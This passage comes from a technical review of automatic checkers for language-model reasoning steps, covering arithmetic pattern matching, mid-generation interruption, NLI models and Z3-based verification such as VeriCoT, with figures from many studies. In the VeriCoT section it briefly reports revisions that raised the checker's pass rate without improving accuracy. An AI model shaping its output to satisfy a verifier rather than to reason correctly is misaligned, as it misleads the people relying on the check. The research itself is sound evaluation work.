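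Chained equations have to be split before they are filtered. If the solver had written "*p* = 480 − 4 = 478", a filter that ran first might discard the whole line because it contains the variable *p*. After the split, the filter discards only *p* = 480 − 4, and the checker still tests the false claim 480 − 4 = 478.

A "holds" verdict is weaker when an equation contains variables, because the checker tests it only at sampled values. The false identity (*x* + 1)² = *x*² + 1 holds at *x* = 0 but fails at *x* = 2, where the sides are 9 and 5. Elimelech and colleagues sample values because symbolic simplification, though more rigorous, can be slow or fail. They describe "holds" as numerical agreement rather than proof.

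The filters also discard some claims worth checking. For example, the checker skips the identity sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 because only one side has a variable, so it would also skip a version with the wrong sign.

### Pattern matching or a language model

Pattern matching takes little computation and gives the same result every time. A check in the experiment by Elimelech and colleagues took about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But a pattern matches only the forms its designer anticipated. The checker misses the wrong multiplication in "Twelve tickets at forty dollars each come to $470" because the sentence has no equals sign.

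Punctuation can cause this kind of code to reject correct answers. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that mark final answers by rewriting correct answers in ways that can't change their value, such as adding a full stop. The programs' acceptance rates for the rewritten answers ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one program in its default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures. A step written in prose usually ends in a full stop, so anyone adapting such a program to check steps should fix this problem first.

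Alternatively, a language model can do the extraction and code can do the calculation. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, a model returns the left side, the right side and the operator between them, and a program tests the relation. The model, Falcon-40B, couldn't reliably produce this structured output without worked examples in its prompt, but it is old, and newer models are probably much better at the task. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) used a copy of the solver to extract the moves from its reasoning about mazes, and found extraction errors in 0.04% of the states. Moves in a maze have a more regular form than sums in prose, so the error rate may be higher for arithmetic.

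A model can parse "twelve tickets at forty dollars", but like a model that splits text into steps, it may correct a wrong number while copying it. Code can guard against this by confirming that every number the model returns appears in the step, in digits or in words. This approach also requires a model call for each step. A reasonable compromise is to try the patterns first and call a model only for sentences that contain numbers but yield no equation.

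### Correct lines that fail

Each of the invented cases below would set off a false alarm in a checker that reads the line literally and compares the two sides exactly.

| Line in the solution | What the code compares | Why the line is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ 3 = 33.33 | 33.333… and 33.33 | The solver rounded the result |
| $2.50 = 250 cents | 2.5 and 250 | The units differ |
| $40 − 5% = $38 | 39.95 and 38 | The 5% is 5% of $40 |
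| 10 + 5 = 3 | 15 and 3 | These are hours on a 12-hour clock |
| √(*x*²) = *x* | 2 and −2, at *x* = −2 | The problem says that *x* is positive |
| *x*² = *x* + 2 | 9 and 5, at *x* = 3 | This is a condition to be solved |

Allowing a fixed percentage of error, the usual remedy for rounding, works badly. The checker in *EngTrace*, a benchmark of engineering problems (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), instead recomputes each result from the numbers printed in the line and tests whether the printed result is correctly rounded to the digits shown. It passes 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.9526 and flags 0.95300, because the value to five decimals is 0.95263. It also allows for rounding in the inputs, so it doesn't require more precision in a result than they can determine.

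Gull and colleagues compared this rule with the alternatives on solutions that reached the right answer, in which engineers had marked the wrong steps.

| Rule for comparing | Precision | Wrong steps found |
|---|---|---|
| Printed digits, with the allowance | 81.7% | 42.7% |
| Printed digits alone | 58.1% | 64.6% |
| Tolerance of 0.1% | 34.5% | 10.7% |
| Tolerance of 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |

The loosest rule raises the fewest objections but also has the worst precision, probably because slips in a solution that still reaches the right answer tend to be tiny. A 1% tolerance lets them through, and most of the lines it still flags are ones the program has misread. The engineers' labels also guided the choice of rule, so the figures in the first row may make performance look slightly better than it is.

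A percentage tolerance can also let through wrong answers when whole numbers are large. One of the programs that Xin tested allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer below that. The other three programs rejected all off-by-one answers. Whole-number sums should have to match exactly.

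Code can convert units before comparing values, as the EngTrace checker does. The last three rows of the table are harder, because nothing in the line shows that it is acceptable. The checker built by Elimelech and colleagues isn't given the question or the earlier steps, and they acknowledge that it can reject claims that are true under a problem's assumptions. Its filter for conditions doesn't help with *x*² = *x* + 2 either, because both sides contain *x*. A builder who has already found each step's premises could use them here, for instance by sampling only positive values if one premise is that *x* is positive. If the code can't tell an identity from a condition, it should abstain.

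Flags on chained equalities are more debatable. People often write "12 × 40 = 480 − 4 = 476" to mean that they multiplied and then subtracted. Splitting the chain at each equals sign gives 12 × 40 = 480 − 4, which is false, although the reasoning and the result are correct. The flag is a false alarm unless the ensemble is meant to check notation.

### Wrong lines that pass

An arithmetic checker will accept a correct calculation that uses the wrong quantity. For example, it would accept 12 × $38 = $456 if the solver had mistakenly applied Mr. Benson's discount to every ticket.

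Arithmetic checkers also miss errors stated in words, even when there is a calculation beside them. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution about water flowing in a channel, which finds the hydraulic radius by dividing the area of the flow by its wetted perimeter. They inverted the formula to *R* = *P*/*A* but left the correct calculation, 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864, unchanged. They planted 60 misstated rules like this, and their automatic checks, which use no language model, flagged none of them.

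More surprisingly, the checker missed many plain calculation errors. The engineers found 178 wrong steps in solutions with right answers, and 175 of these were calculation errors, which the checker is meant to catch. It found 42.7% of the 178. Some of the others fell within its allowance for rounded inputs, but even without the allowance it found only 64.6%. It presumably couldn't read most of the rest. Across all the solutions, including those with wrong answers, it found 31.7% of the wrong steps.

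### Interrupting the solver

A checker that takes milliseconds can run while the solver is still writing. If it catches a wrong sum early, the solver can avoid basing the rest of its answer on that error.

The *interwhen* system does this for any rule that code can test. After every 40 paragraph breaks, a copy of the solver reads the reasoning so far and extracts the values that the checkers need. Each checker returns true, false or unknown. The solver keeps writing in the meantime. If a checker finds a violation, the system deletes what the solver has written since the copy was made and explains the fault to the solver. After five corrections, the system stops and returns no solution.

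Bhat and colleagues tested interwhen on the Game of 24, where the player has to make 24 from four given numbers. The gain was mainly a reduction in tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). With interwhen, Qwen3-30B solved 97.2% of the puzzles and used 61.6% as many tokens as it did unaided. When it instead wrote out a full solution, criticised it and tried again, it solved 96.1% and used 116.3% as many tokens as it did unaided.

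Elimelech and colleagues don't use the extra copy of the model. Their pattern matcher scans the solver's output as it arrives and sends each finished equation to SymPy, a symbolic mathematics program. If an equation fails, the system deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a short remark, worded as if the solver had written it. The remark identifies the line as wrong, gives the two values that don't match and suggests redoing the step, but doesn't include the correct result. The wrong line stays in the text so that the remark has something to refer to. The system intervenes at most three times per question.

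They ran this on 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a symbolic mathematics benchmark they had also created. Three open-weight models attempted each problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers without the checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Right answers with the checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
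| Problems solved in all five attempts, without and with | 796, 958 | 428, 451 | 254, 255 |
| Answers interrupted | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in points | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Extra tokens | 6% | 7% | 7% |

Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, so there were 1.8% to 14.9% fewer wrong answers. The interruptions deleted only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average, so nearly all the extra length came from the solver redoing its work.

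To find out where the gain came from, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same detection rule over finished answers from the unchecked runs, so that they could compare flagged answers with and without checking. Accuracy was higher with checking among the flagged answers and hardly different among the others. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that it had solved in one to three of four other attempts. The checker seems to make a model more reliable on problems it can already solve sometimes.

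The rule found a violation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers from the unchecked runs, depending on the model. With the checker on, the models got 21% to 51% of those problems right. The second range overstates the checker's effect, because a model that retries problems it got wrong will get some of them right even without a checker. The gain of 6.0 to 10.2 points among flagged answers is a better measure, since it also counts answers that went from right to wrong.

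Two features of the experiment probably favour the method. Symbolic mathematics is full of explicit equations, so the checker has more to check than it would in most arguments. The experiment also compared the method only with uninterrupted writing. Having the solver redo a line chosen at random might also have brought some improvement, because of the extra reasoning.

### The flagged answers that were right

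The published figures for Qwen3-30B also give a minimum for how often the checker objected to something in a solution that ended correctly. Without the checker, 37.6% of the answers were wrong. The rule flagged at most 72% of these, the highest figure for any of the three models, so answers that were both wrong and flagged made up at most 27% of all answers (0.72 × 37.6). But the rule flagged at least 53% of all answers, so at least 26% or so were flagged although the final answer was right. That is about half of the flagged answers and more than 40% of the right ones.

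These flags have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for anyone building a checker. Some may be false alarms like those in the table above, such as an equation that the solver meant as a condition. Others may be real slips that the solver later repaired or that didn't affect the result. Elimelech and colleagues don't report checking the flagged lines by hand, so their figures can't separate the two. Reading a hundred of those lines would help considerably in telling them apart.

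False alarms matter more when they interrupt the solver than when they only go into a log, because the solver may "correct" a line that was right. Bhat and colleagues worked out when this does harm, using a simplified model in which a solution is either on track or off track at each step. Suppose an unaided solver leaves the track with probability δ per step and returns to it with probability γ. In the long run it is on track a share γ/(γ + δ) of the time. A checker changes the probability of staying on track to *a* and the probability of returning to *b*:

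*a* = β′(1 − δ) + (1 − β′)φ_safe

*b* = βφ_fix + (1 − β)γ

Here β′ is the chance that the checker passes a correct state, and β is the chance that it flags a wrong one. After a false alarm the solver stays on track with probability φ_safe, and after a justified flag it recovers with probability φ_fix. The long-run share of states that are on track becomes *b*/(*b* + 1 − *a*).

In an invented example with δ at 2% and γ at 10%, the unaided solver is on track 83% of the time. A checker that flags half the wrong states and 5% of the correct ones raises that share to 93%, if the solver recovers after half of the justified flags and stays on track after 90% of the false alarms. If the checker instead catches only a tenth of the wrong states, and the solver goes off track after half of the false alarms, the share falls to 76%, which is worse than having no checker. So a fairly high rate of false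 alarms is tolerable if the solver can recheck a correct line and keep it. The net gain among flagged answers suggests that the three models in the ASyMOB experiment could usually do that, whatever the flags were.

### How often a flag is right

Enforce claims 100% precision for Verity's recomputation pass but reports no test of that claim. Gull and colleagues measured the precision of a comparable checker. An engineer read flagged calculations from models that had not been used to design the checker, and reached a decision on 189 of them. Of these, 171 were real errors, a precision of 90.5%. Precision varied with the model that wrote the solution, and for GLM-5.3-Flash only 12 of 19 flags were correct.

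The same checker raised no flags on the 6,875 calculations it read in the benchmark's own reference solutions, which are correct and were written by a program in a consistent format. This suggests that the false alarms come mostly from the way models write rather than from the recomputing. Verity's pass may do better than 90%, since everyday sums and unit conversions are simpler than engineering calculations. But even 300 hand-checked flags with no false ones would only support a claim that about 99% of flags are right, at 95% confidence.

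These results help a little to explain the flagged right answers. In EngTrace, between 0.6% and 23.2% of a model's right answers contained a flagged calculation, and most of the flags were justified. Real slips are therefore common in solutions with right answers, at least for some models. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate and also wrote out the most arithmetic, with about ten readable calculations per solution compared with three to six for most models. Still, engineering solutions consist largely of numbers, and a checker for symbolic mathematics has many more chances to mistake a condition for a claim.

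Most other published error rates for rule-based mathematics checkers concern final answers, which the program compares with an answer key. The typical difficulty is recognising the same number written in two different forms. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a rule-based checker marked 500 answers to competition problems, wrongly rejecting 52 and wrongly accepting none. One of the 52 was 0.028672, which the key gave as 448/15625. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports similar results for two widely used checkers on four datasets. Every answer they accepted was right, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of the right answers.

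That paper reports a precision of 1 for both checkers, where precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The precision of a checker's flags is instead the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were right, so the rejections had a precision of 61.5%. A checker could therefore have near-perfect precision on the answers it accepts even if more than a third of its rejections were mistaken.

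Xin's tests show that abstentions can also distort such rates. One program returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewritten correct answers, and accepted every one that it judged. Its false-alarm rate on these answers is 12.7% if a crash counts as a rejection, and zero if a crash counts as an abstention. This is the same program that accepted off-by-one answers from 10,000 upward, and the false-alarm rate does not measure those misses.

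### How many errors are arithmetic

Even a perfect arithmetic checker catches only arithmetic errors, and how common those are depends heavily on the problems. Gull and colleagues had three engineers read each of 137 wrong answers by four recent models. The engineers worked through a list of possible causes, from most to least fundamental, and could choose "calculation" only if the setup, formula, units and signs were all correct. A majority chose it for 87 of the 137 answers (64%). Calculation accounted for 88% of the engineers' individual judgements on easy problems and 57% on advanced ones.

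Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, produced 57 of the 87, and both ran without a separate reasoning stage. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 96.9%. For the larger GPT-5.4, the share of right answers with a flagged calculation fell from 11.7% to 2.7%. Calculation slips are probably becoming rarer in the strongest systems, so an arithmetic checker would find fewer of them.

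The share is much lower on a broader set of mathematics problems. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 135 reasoning errors in arithmetic and algebraic manipulation, 230 in logic, 185 in understanding the problem and 32 in mathematical knowledge. Arithmetic and algebra make up 23% of the errors in these four classes. Many of the misunderstandings came from misreading a figure or table, or from ignoring a condition in the question, which can happen even when every calculation is correct.

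## Detecting contradictions with NLI models and logic solvers

Many errors involve no calculation, so an arithmetic checker will abstain on them. A chain can contradict the question or itself, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. Catching these errors requires comparing what statements mean. An NLI model takes two texts as they stand and estimates whether one entails the other, contradicts it, or does neither. A logic solver gives exact answers, but only about formulas, so a language model has to translate each step first, and the translation may be wrong even when the logic is right.

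### The three labels

An NLI model receives two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and returns a probability for each of three labels. Suppose the premise is "Anna's flight landed in Rome at noon". The hypothesis "Anna's flight landed in Italy" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "Anna's flight never took off" is a contradiction, because the two can't both be true. "Anna lost her luggage" is neutral, because the premise doesn't settle it. Swapping the premise and hypothesis can change the label, since a flight that landed in Italy need not have landed in Rome.

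When an NLI model checks a reasoning chain, the hypothesis is the step being tested, and the premise depends on the purpose of the check. To test whether the step follows from earlier ones, the builder must join everything the step relies on into one premise. To test whether a document supports a factual claim, the builder uses a passage from the document as the premise. A single earlier step is enough only for finding a direct conflict with that step.

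Long premises cause trouble. The NLI model in Verity is a version of DeBERTa-v3-large, and *Revisiting NLI* (2025) describes another version, trained on 885,242 pairs from 33 datasets. Many standard NLI datasets have premises of a single short sentence. A full document is much longer, and most of it is usually irrelevant to the claim, as *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) notes. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore splits the document into chunks *k* and scores a claim *c* by its best support minus its strongest contradiction:

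Score(*c*) = max<sub>*k*</sub> P(entailment | *k*, *c*) − max<sub>*k*</sub> P(contradiction | *k*, *c*)

The two maxima can come from different chunks. If one chunk entails the claim with probability 0.9 and another contradicts it with probability 0.7, the score is only 0.2, which correctly reflects the conflicting evidence in the document. But the formula gives little support to a claim that follows only from two chunks combined, as conclusions in a reasoning chain often do.

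NLI models differ in the order in which they output the three labels, so a checker that assumes the wrong order may mistake entailments for contradictions. *StepGap* (2026), which combines an NLI model with a language model, tests for this at startup by pairing the sentence "A cat is an animal" with itself and checking which output is highest. This identifies the entailment output but doesn't distinguish the other two, so a builder should also test a clearly contradictory pair. StepGap treats a pair as neutral unless entailment or contradiction reaches a probability of 0.5.

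### Unsupported is not the same as contradicted

A builder has to decide how to treat pairs that the NLI model labels neutral. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), a vision model describes a video frame without seeing the claim that cites it, and an NLI model compares the description with the claim. The check rejected 11 fabricated claims, or 79% of those tested, labelling 7 neutral and 4 contradictory. If a claim mentions a car that isn't in the frame, the description will list what is there without noting that there is no car. A checker that flagged only contradictions would have caught about 29% of the fabrications.

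Flagging every neutral pair would also flag some true steps, as a dataset called REVEAL shows. To build it, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, collected 1,002 reasoning chains from three language models and had people label each step. Annotators compared each step that stated a fact with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia, and found neither support nor contradiction for 38.6% of these steps. The researchers then examined 40 of the unsupported steps and found that 21 were true. In 13 of those, the paragraph was relevant, but the reader needed other knowledge to confirm the step, such as which teams play in Spain's La Liga.

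So a checker that flagged unsupported steps in this setting would raise about one false alarm for every real error, partly because the evidence arrived after the model had written its answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a newer set of labelled steps, the model gets the documents before it reasons, so an unsupported step there does show that the model failed to follow them.

The meaning of a neutral label therefore depends on the premise. If the premise is supposed to contain everything the step needs, neutral means that the step doesn't follow, and the checker should flag it. If the premise is only one retrieved paragraph or one earlier step, even a good step will normally be labeled neutral, so the checker should abstain.

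Neutral also seems to be the hardest label to get right. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier to compare claims with evidence, using four general fact-checking datasets and one about climate. On held-out examples from the same datasets, its F1 score was 0.955 for supported claims, 0.920 for refuted ones and 0.782 for those with insufficient evidence.

### Comparing every pair of steps

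A builder who doesn't know which steps depend on which could compare every pair. A chain of *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 steps make 45 pairs. If the NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent pairs, and its errors are independent, it will flag 36% of sound ten-step chains (1 − 0.99<sup>45</sup>). With 20 steps there are 190 pairs, and it will flag 85% of sound chains. To flag only 5% of sound ten-step chains, the model would need an error rate of about 0.11% per pair.

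The errors are probably not independent, because an awkwardly worded step appears in nine of the 45 pairs and may confuse the model in several of them. That would concentrate the false alarms in fewer chains, but the average would still be 0.45 per chain. Enforce doesn't explain why Verity leaves pairwise comparison within an answer off by default, but these false alarms would be a good reason.

Many of the false alarms probably come from comparing statements about different things. A bill of $480 before a discount and one of $476 after it don't conflict, but the sentences look alike and the numbers differ. *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) uses a language model to compare claims from several attempts at one question, and tells it to abstain when the claims concern different quantities, entities, scopes or conditions. An NLI model can't abstain, so it should label such a pair neutral, but it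 may label it a contradiction instead.

Pairwise comparison also misses contradictions that need three statements. In an example from Song, Son and Lee (2025), *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, one statement puts a train's arrival at either 8 or 9 in the morning, a second rules out 8, and a third rules out 9. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. The researchers built two datasets. Set-SNLI includes some contradictions of this kind, while every inconsistent set in Set-LConVQA contains a directly conflicting pair. They asked language models to judge either each pair or the whole set. OpenAI's o3-mini, writing out its reasoning, had a macro-F1 of 0.655 on Set-SNLI when judging pairs and 0.919 when judging whole sets. Its score also rose on Set-LConVQA, from 0.908 to 0.974, even though pairs should be enough there.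 GPT-4o went from 0.493 to 0.710 on Set-SNLI. Half of the test sets were consistent, so 0.493 is no better than guessing.

Song and colleagues also trained a much smaller model to score whole sets of statements. It reached 0.981 on Set-SNLI after training on that dataset, but only 0.432 after training solely on the other dataset. A builder with many labelled examples from the target domain could consider such a model, but otherwise it is safer to give a language model the whole list of statements.

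### From reasoning metrics to the REVEAL test

NLI was one of the first tools for scoring reasoning automatically. ROSCOE, a set of metrics that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2023, treats both support from a source and logical correctness as NLI problems, and adds scores for qualities such as grammar and informativeness. ReCEval, published by Prasad and colleagues the same year, scores reasoning chains for correctness and informativeness. Jacovi and colleagues point out that neither came with a fully labelled benchmark of chains that answer open factual questions. REVEAL was meant to fill that gap.

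The test compared an 11-billion-parameter NLI model, based on Google's T5, with language models given a few worked examples in the prompt. A separate model first rewrote the factual steps so that each made sense alone, for instance by replacing pronouns with names. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100. In the middle column, the checker had to distinguish contradicted steps from unsupported ones.

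| Checker | Does the evidence support the step? | Supported, contradicted or neither? | Does the step follow from earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 NLI model (11B) | 88.4 | 55.0 | 47.3 |
| PaLM-2-L | 85.9 | 70.7 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (540B) | 85.1 | 66.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 51.3 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 65.2 | 50.4 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at deciding whether a paragraph supports a step, ahead of a language model about 50 times its size. It was the worst at deciding whether a step follows from the earlier ones. About 80% of those steps were correct, so a checker that called every step correct would have scored 44.4, and the NLI model scored only slightly higher. The researchers conclude that training on simple factual claims doesn't carry over to complex logical structures. Another possible explanation for the score of 55.0 in the middle column is that this particular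 model returns a single number for entailment and has no separate output for contradiction.

On the logic question, the prompted models tended to label steps "correct", while the NLI model tended to label them "incorrect". Jacovi and colleagues report that the prompted models had an F1 above 85 on correct steps but only about 33 to 47 on incorrect ones. That lower range can't include PaLM-2-L, because its average of 77.6 requires at least 55 on incorrect steps. Judging steps separately also improved decisions to accept or reject whole chains. GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it judged each chain as a whole and 71.9 when a program combined its verdicts on the individual steps.

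A second test from the same year shows a similar split. Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, counted neutral and contradictory pairs together as "not supported" and sampled 100 examples from each of ten datasets, most of which have premises of several sentences. RoBERTa, a small model trained on NLI data, scored 0.92 on a fact-checking dataset, compared with 0.86 for GPT-4. On a reading-comprehension dataset, RoBERTa scored 0.41 and GPT-4 scored 0.68. Across all ten datasets, RoBERTa averaged 0.63, GPT-4 0.75 and people 0.73.

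### Language models on the same kind of question since then

Later results come from different tasks and scoring rules, so they aren't directly comparable with the table above. The closest are in *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025), which tested whether newer models could tell if the logic was correct in 240 of REVEAL's answers. GPT-4o was right on 79.2% of the answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, but on only 55.0% of those to MuSiQue, whose questions combine two facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 75.8% for StrategyQA and 64.2% for MuSiQue.

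These models often rejected sound reasoning, sometimes because they treated a false fact as a bad inference. The prompted models in the original REVEAL test had mostly made the opposite error, accepting unsound reasoning. A builder therefore has to test each model and prompt to see whether it is too strict or too lenient.

Accuracy also varies a lot with the kind of reasoning. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), language models checked reasoning about medical statements. Their accuracy was 98% to 100% on questions of cause and effect, but 20% to 60% in the hardest category, which the paper calls compositional grounding. The scoring counted a checker as right if it rejected reasoning that led to a wrong label and accepted reasoning that led to a right one. A checker that correctly rejected bad reasoning behind a right label would therefore have been marked wrong,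 so the figures may understate the accuracy of some checkers.

All these models are at least a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The improvement seems likely to be largest on the three-statement contradictions above, because o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o by about 0.2 on them.

### What a logic solver decides

A logic solver such as Z3 takes a list of formulas and determines whether they can all be true at once. If they can, they are satisfiable, and the solver can return an assignment of values that makes them true. This also gives a test for entailment. Premises *P* entail a claim *q* exactly when *P* and "not *q*" can't be true together. Running the solver twice, once with the claim and once with its negation, separates four cases:

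| *P* with *q* | *P* with "not *q*" | Conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | Impossible | The premises entail the claim | Pass |
| Impossible | Possible | The premises contradict the claim | Flag |
| Possible | Possible | The premises don't settle the claim | Depends on whether the premises are complete |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict one another | Abstain, and report the premises |

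*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the third case. Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A language model concluded that Diana scored higher than Bob. Z3 would find that the premises allow this conclusion, for instance if Diana had the top score, but also allow it to be false. If Alice scored 4, Bob 3, Diana 2 and Charlie 1, every premise is true and the conclusion is false. Such a counterexample is more useful than a flag alone because anyone can check it by hand.

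In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every claim (last row of the table), because the premises can never all be true while the claim is false. A checker that ran only the entailment test would therefore pass every step after a contradiction entered its premises. The program by Pei and colleagues avoids this by first testing the premises alone and stopping with an error if they conflict.

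The contradiction may already be in the question. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), a paper on tax law, uses a separate call to a language model to label the facts of a case as sufficient, incomplete or contradictory, and withholds the answer if they are contradictory. The same check could run before a logic solver starts.

### VeriCoT on a three-line chain

*VeriCoT* applies these tests to each step in turn. A language model translates the step into a formula, extending the vocabulary up to three times if the existing terms are not enough. If the translation still fails, the step is "untranslatable". Otherwise, Z3 tests whether the established statements contradict the formula, and then whether they entail it. If they do neither, the model looks for a missing premise. If it finds no adequate premise, the step is "ungrounded".

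The paper's own example, slightly shortened, concerns a document which provides that children qualify for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The chain runs:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
3. Therefore Charlie qualifies.

Z3 can neither confirm nor contradict step 1, because no facts have been established yet. The model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as premises, so the step passes. Step 2 becomes *age*(*charlie*, 2023) ≤ 18. Z3 can't derive this from the birth year alone, because it has no rule connecting birth years to ages. The model supplies the common-sense rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. For step 3, the model takes the rule from the document.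 Someone who is at most 18 is under 21, so Charlie qualifies.

Suppose step 2 had claimed that Charlie is at most 15. According to *VeriCoT*, the checker would report a contradiction, but the premises given there don't produce one. Charlie could be 14, which is both at most 15 and at most 18, so Z3 would find the step possible but unsupported. It would find a contradiction only if the language model also supplied a lower limit, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. This shows how much the result depends on which premises the language model adds.

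VeriCoT may flag a true step because an earlier false one passed the check, as in the concert-ticket example. It then leaves the true step out of its established statements and continues.

### What a VeriCoT pass is worth

The researchers ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProofWriter (small artificial sets of facts and rules), BioASQ (biomedical questions) and SARA (tax law questions). The fourth row below follows from the paper's other figures but isn't reported there.

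| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that passed without the search for missing premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among chains that did not pass | 61% | 80% | 79% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

The second row shows that ordinary reasoning almost never contains everything a formal proof needs. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) provides further evidence from tests of Explanation-Refiner, a system that translates written explanations for a theorem prover and revises those that fail. With GPT-4o, the prover accepted 31% of explanations at the first attempt on e-SNLI and 2% on WorldTree. After several rounds of revision, these rates rose to 71% and 13%.

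Passing VeriCoT is informative on ProofWriter, where chains that pass reach the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 61% for chains that fail. On BioASQ the difference is only four percentage points. Some failed chains may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning, which the table can't show. Even so, a component that flagged every failure would flag 75% of the biomedical chains, most of which reached the right answer.

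The most common failure was "ungrounded". It makes sense for an ensemble to flag contradictions, abstain on steps that can't be translated, and send ungrounded steps to a critic with a note on what seems to be missing.

A language model acting as judge rejected 7% to 16% of the premises that VeriCoT added from common sense, depending on the dataset. A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without reasoning any better. When the researchers returned VeriCoT's objections and asked for a revision, the pass rate on ProofWriter rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but the share of right answers fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. On the other two datasets, pass rates rose by 8 and 10 points and accuracy by about 1 point, so the revisions seem mostly to have made the reasoning easier to verify.

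### Errors in the translation

Z3's result holds for the formulas it is given, and it applies to the original step only if the translation into those formulas is correct. A translated formula may fail to run, or it may run but mean something different from the step. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which checks steps with a theorem prover, therefore scores translations separately on whether they execute and whether they are logically equivalent to the intended formula.

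Pei and colleagues had a language model translate a whole argument into a Python function that calls Z3. The model could add unstated common knowledge. For REVEAL, they reported separately how often the translations ran and how often they gave the right verdict.

| Dataset and model | Translations that ran | Right verdicts among those that ran | Right verdicts overall | Same model without Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
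| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 71.7% | 82.6% | 59.2% | 79.2% |
| StrategyQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.5% | 82.8% | 68.3% | 75.8% |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 80.8% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 55.0% |
| MuSiQue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.5% | 84.7% | 78.3% | 64.2% |

The overall figures count every failed translation as a wrong verdict, which is why Z3 appears to hurt accuracy on StrategyQA. An ensemble would treat these failures as abstentions instead. Counted that way, GPT-4o with Z3 judges 71.7% of the StrategyQA arguments and is right on 82.6% of those, slightly better than the 79.2% for GPT-4o alone. The comparison is somewhat generous to Z3, because arguments that translate easily may also be easier to judge.

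Getting more translations to run doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. On FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems written by people, many of GPT-4o's programs crashed because they mixed up types of object, such as people and places. Pei and colleagues added a worked example that treated everything as one type. The share of programs that ran rose from 73.4% to 96.1%, but among those that ran, the share with the right verdict fell from 79.9% to 73.8%. The extra programs may have covered harder problems. The researchers also think the single type made the model less flexible in defining relations, and it gave more "uncertain" verdicts.

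Common knowledge had mixed effects too. On StrategyQA, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.8% to 82.6%, counting only programs that ran. On ProofWriter, where the rules are often deliberately false, common knowledge clashed with the given facts, and fewer programs ran.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell bad translations from bad reasoning by translating each chain of reasoning twice into Prolog, a logic programming language. One translation follows the text closely. For the other, the model first restates each step more strictly, making its scope and assumptions explicit, and then translates the restatement. SymDiag treats the problem as a translation error if the two translations give a step different meanings, or if an apparent error disappears after a small change that the text allows, such as renaming a variable. A chain passes if all its steps pass in at least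 one approved translation.

Before this audit, 46.6% of cases failed. Prolog syntax errors accounted for 20.1 percentage points and execution failures for another 5.5, so more than half of the failures reflected the translation rather than the reasoning. After three rounds of feedback, syntax errors fell to nearly zero and the pass rate rose from 53.4% to 81.4%.

The audit is less likely to catch translations that run but mean the wrong thing. The same language model writes both versions, so it can mistranslate a sentence the same way twice, and the two versions will agree. Under the rule about small changes, the audit may also overlook a real error if the change happens to repair it.

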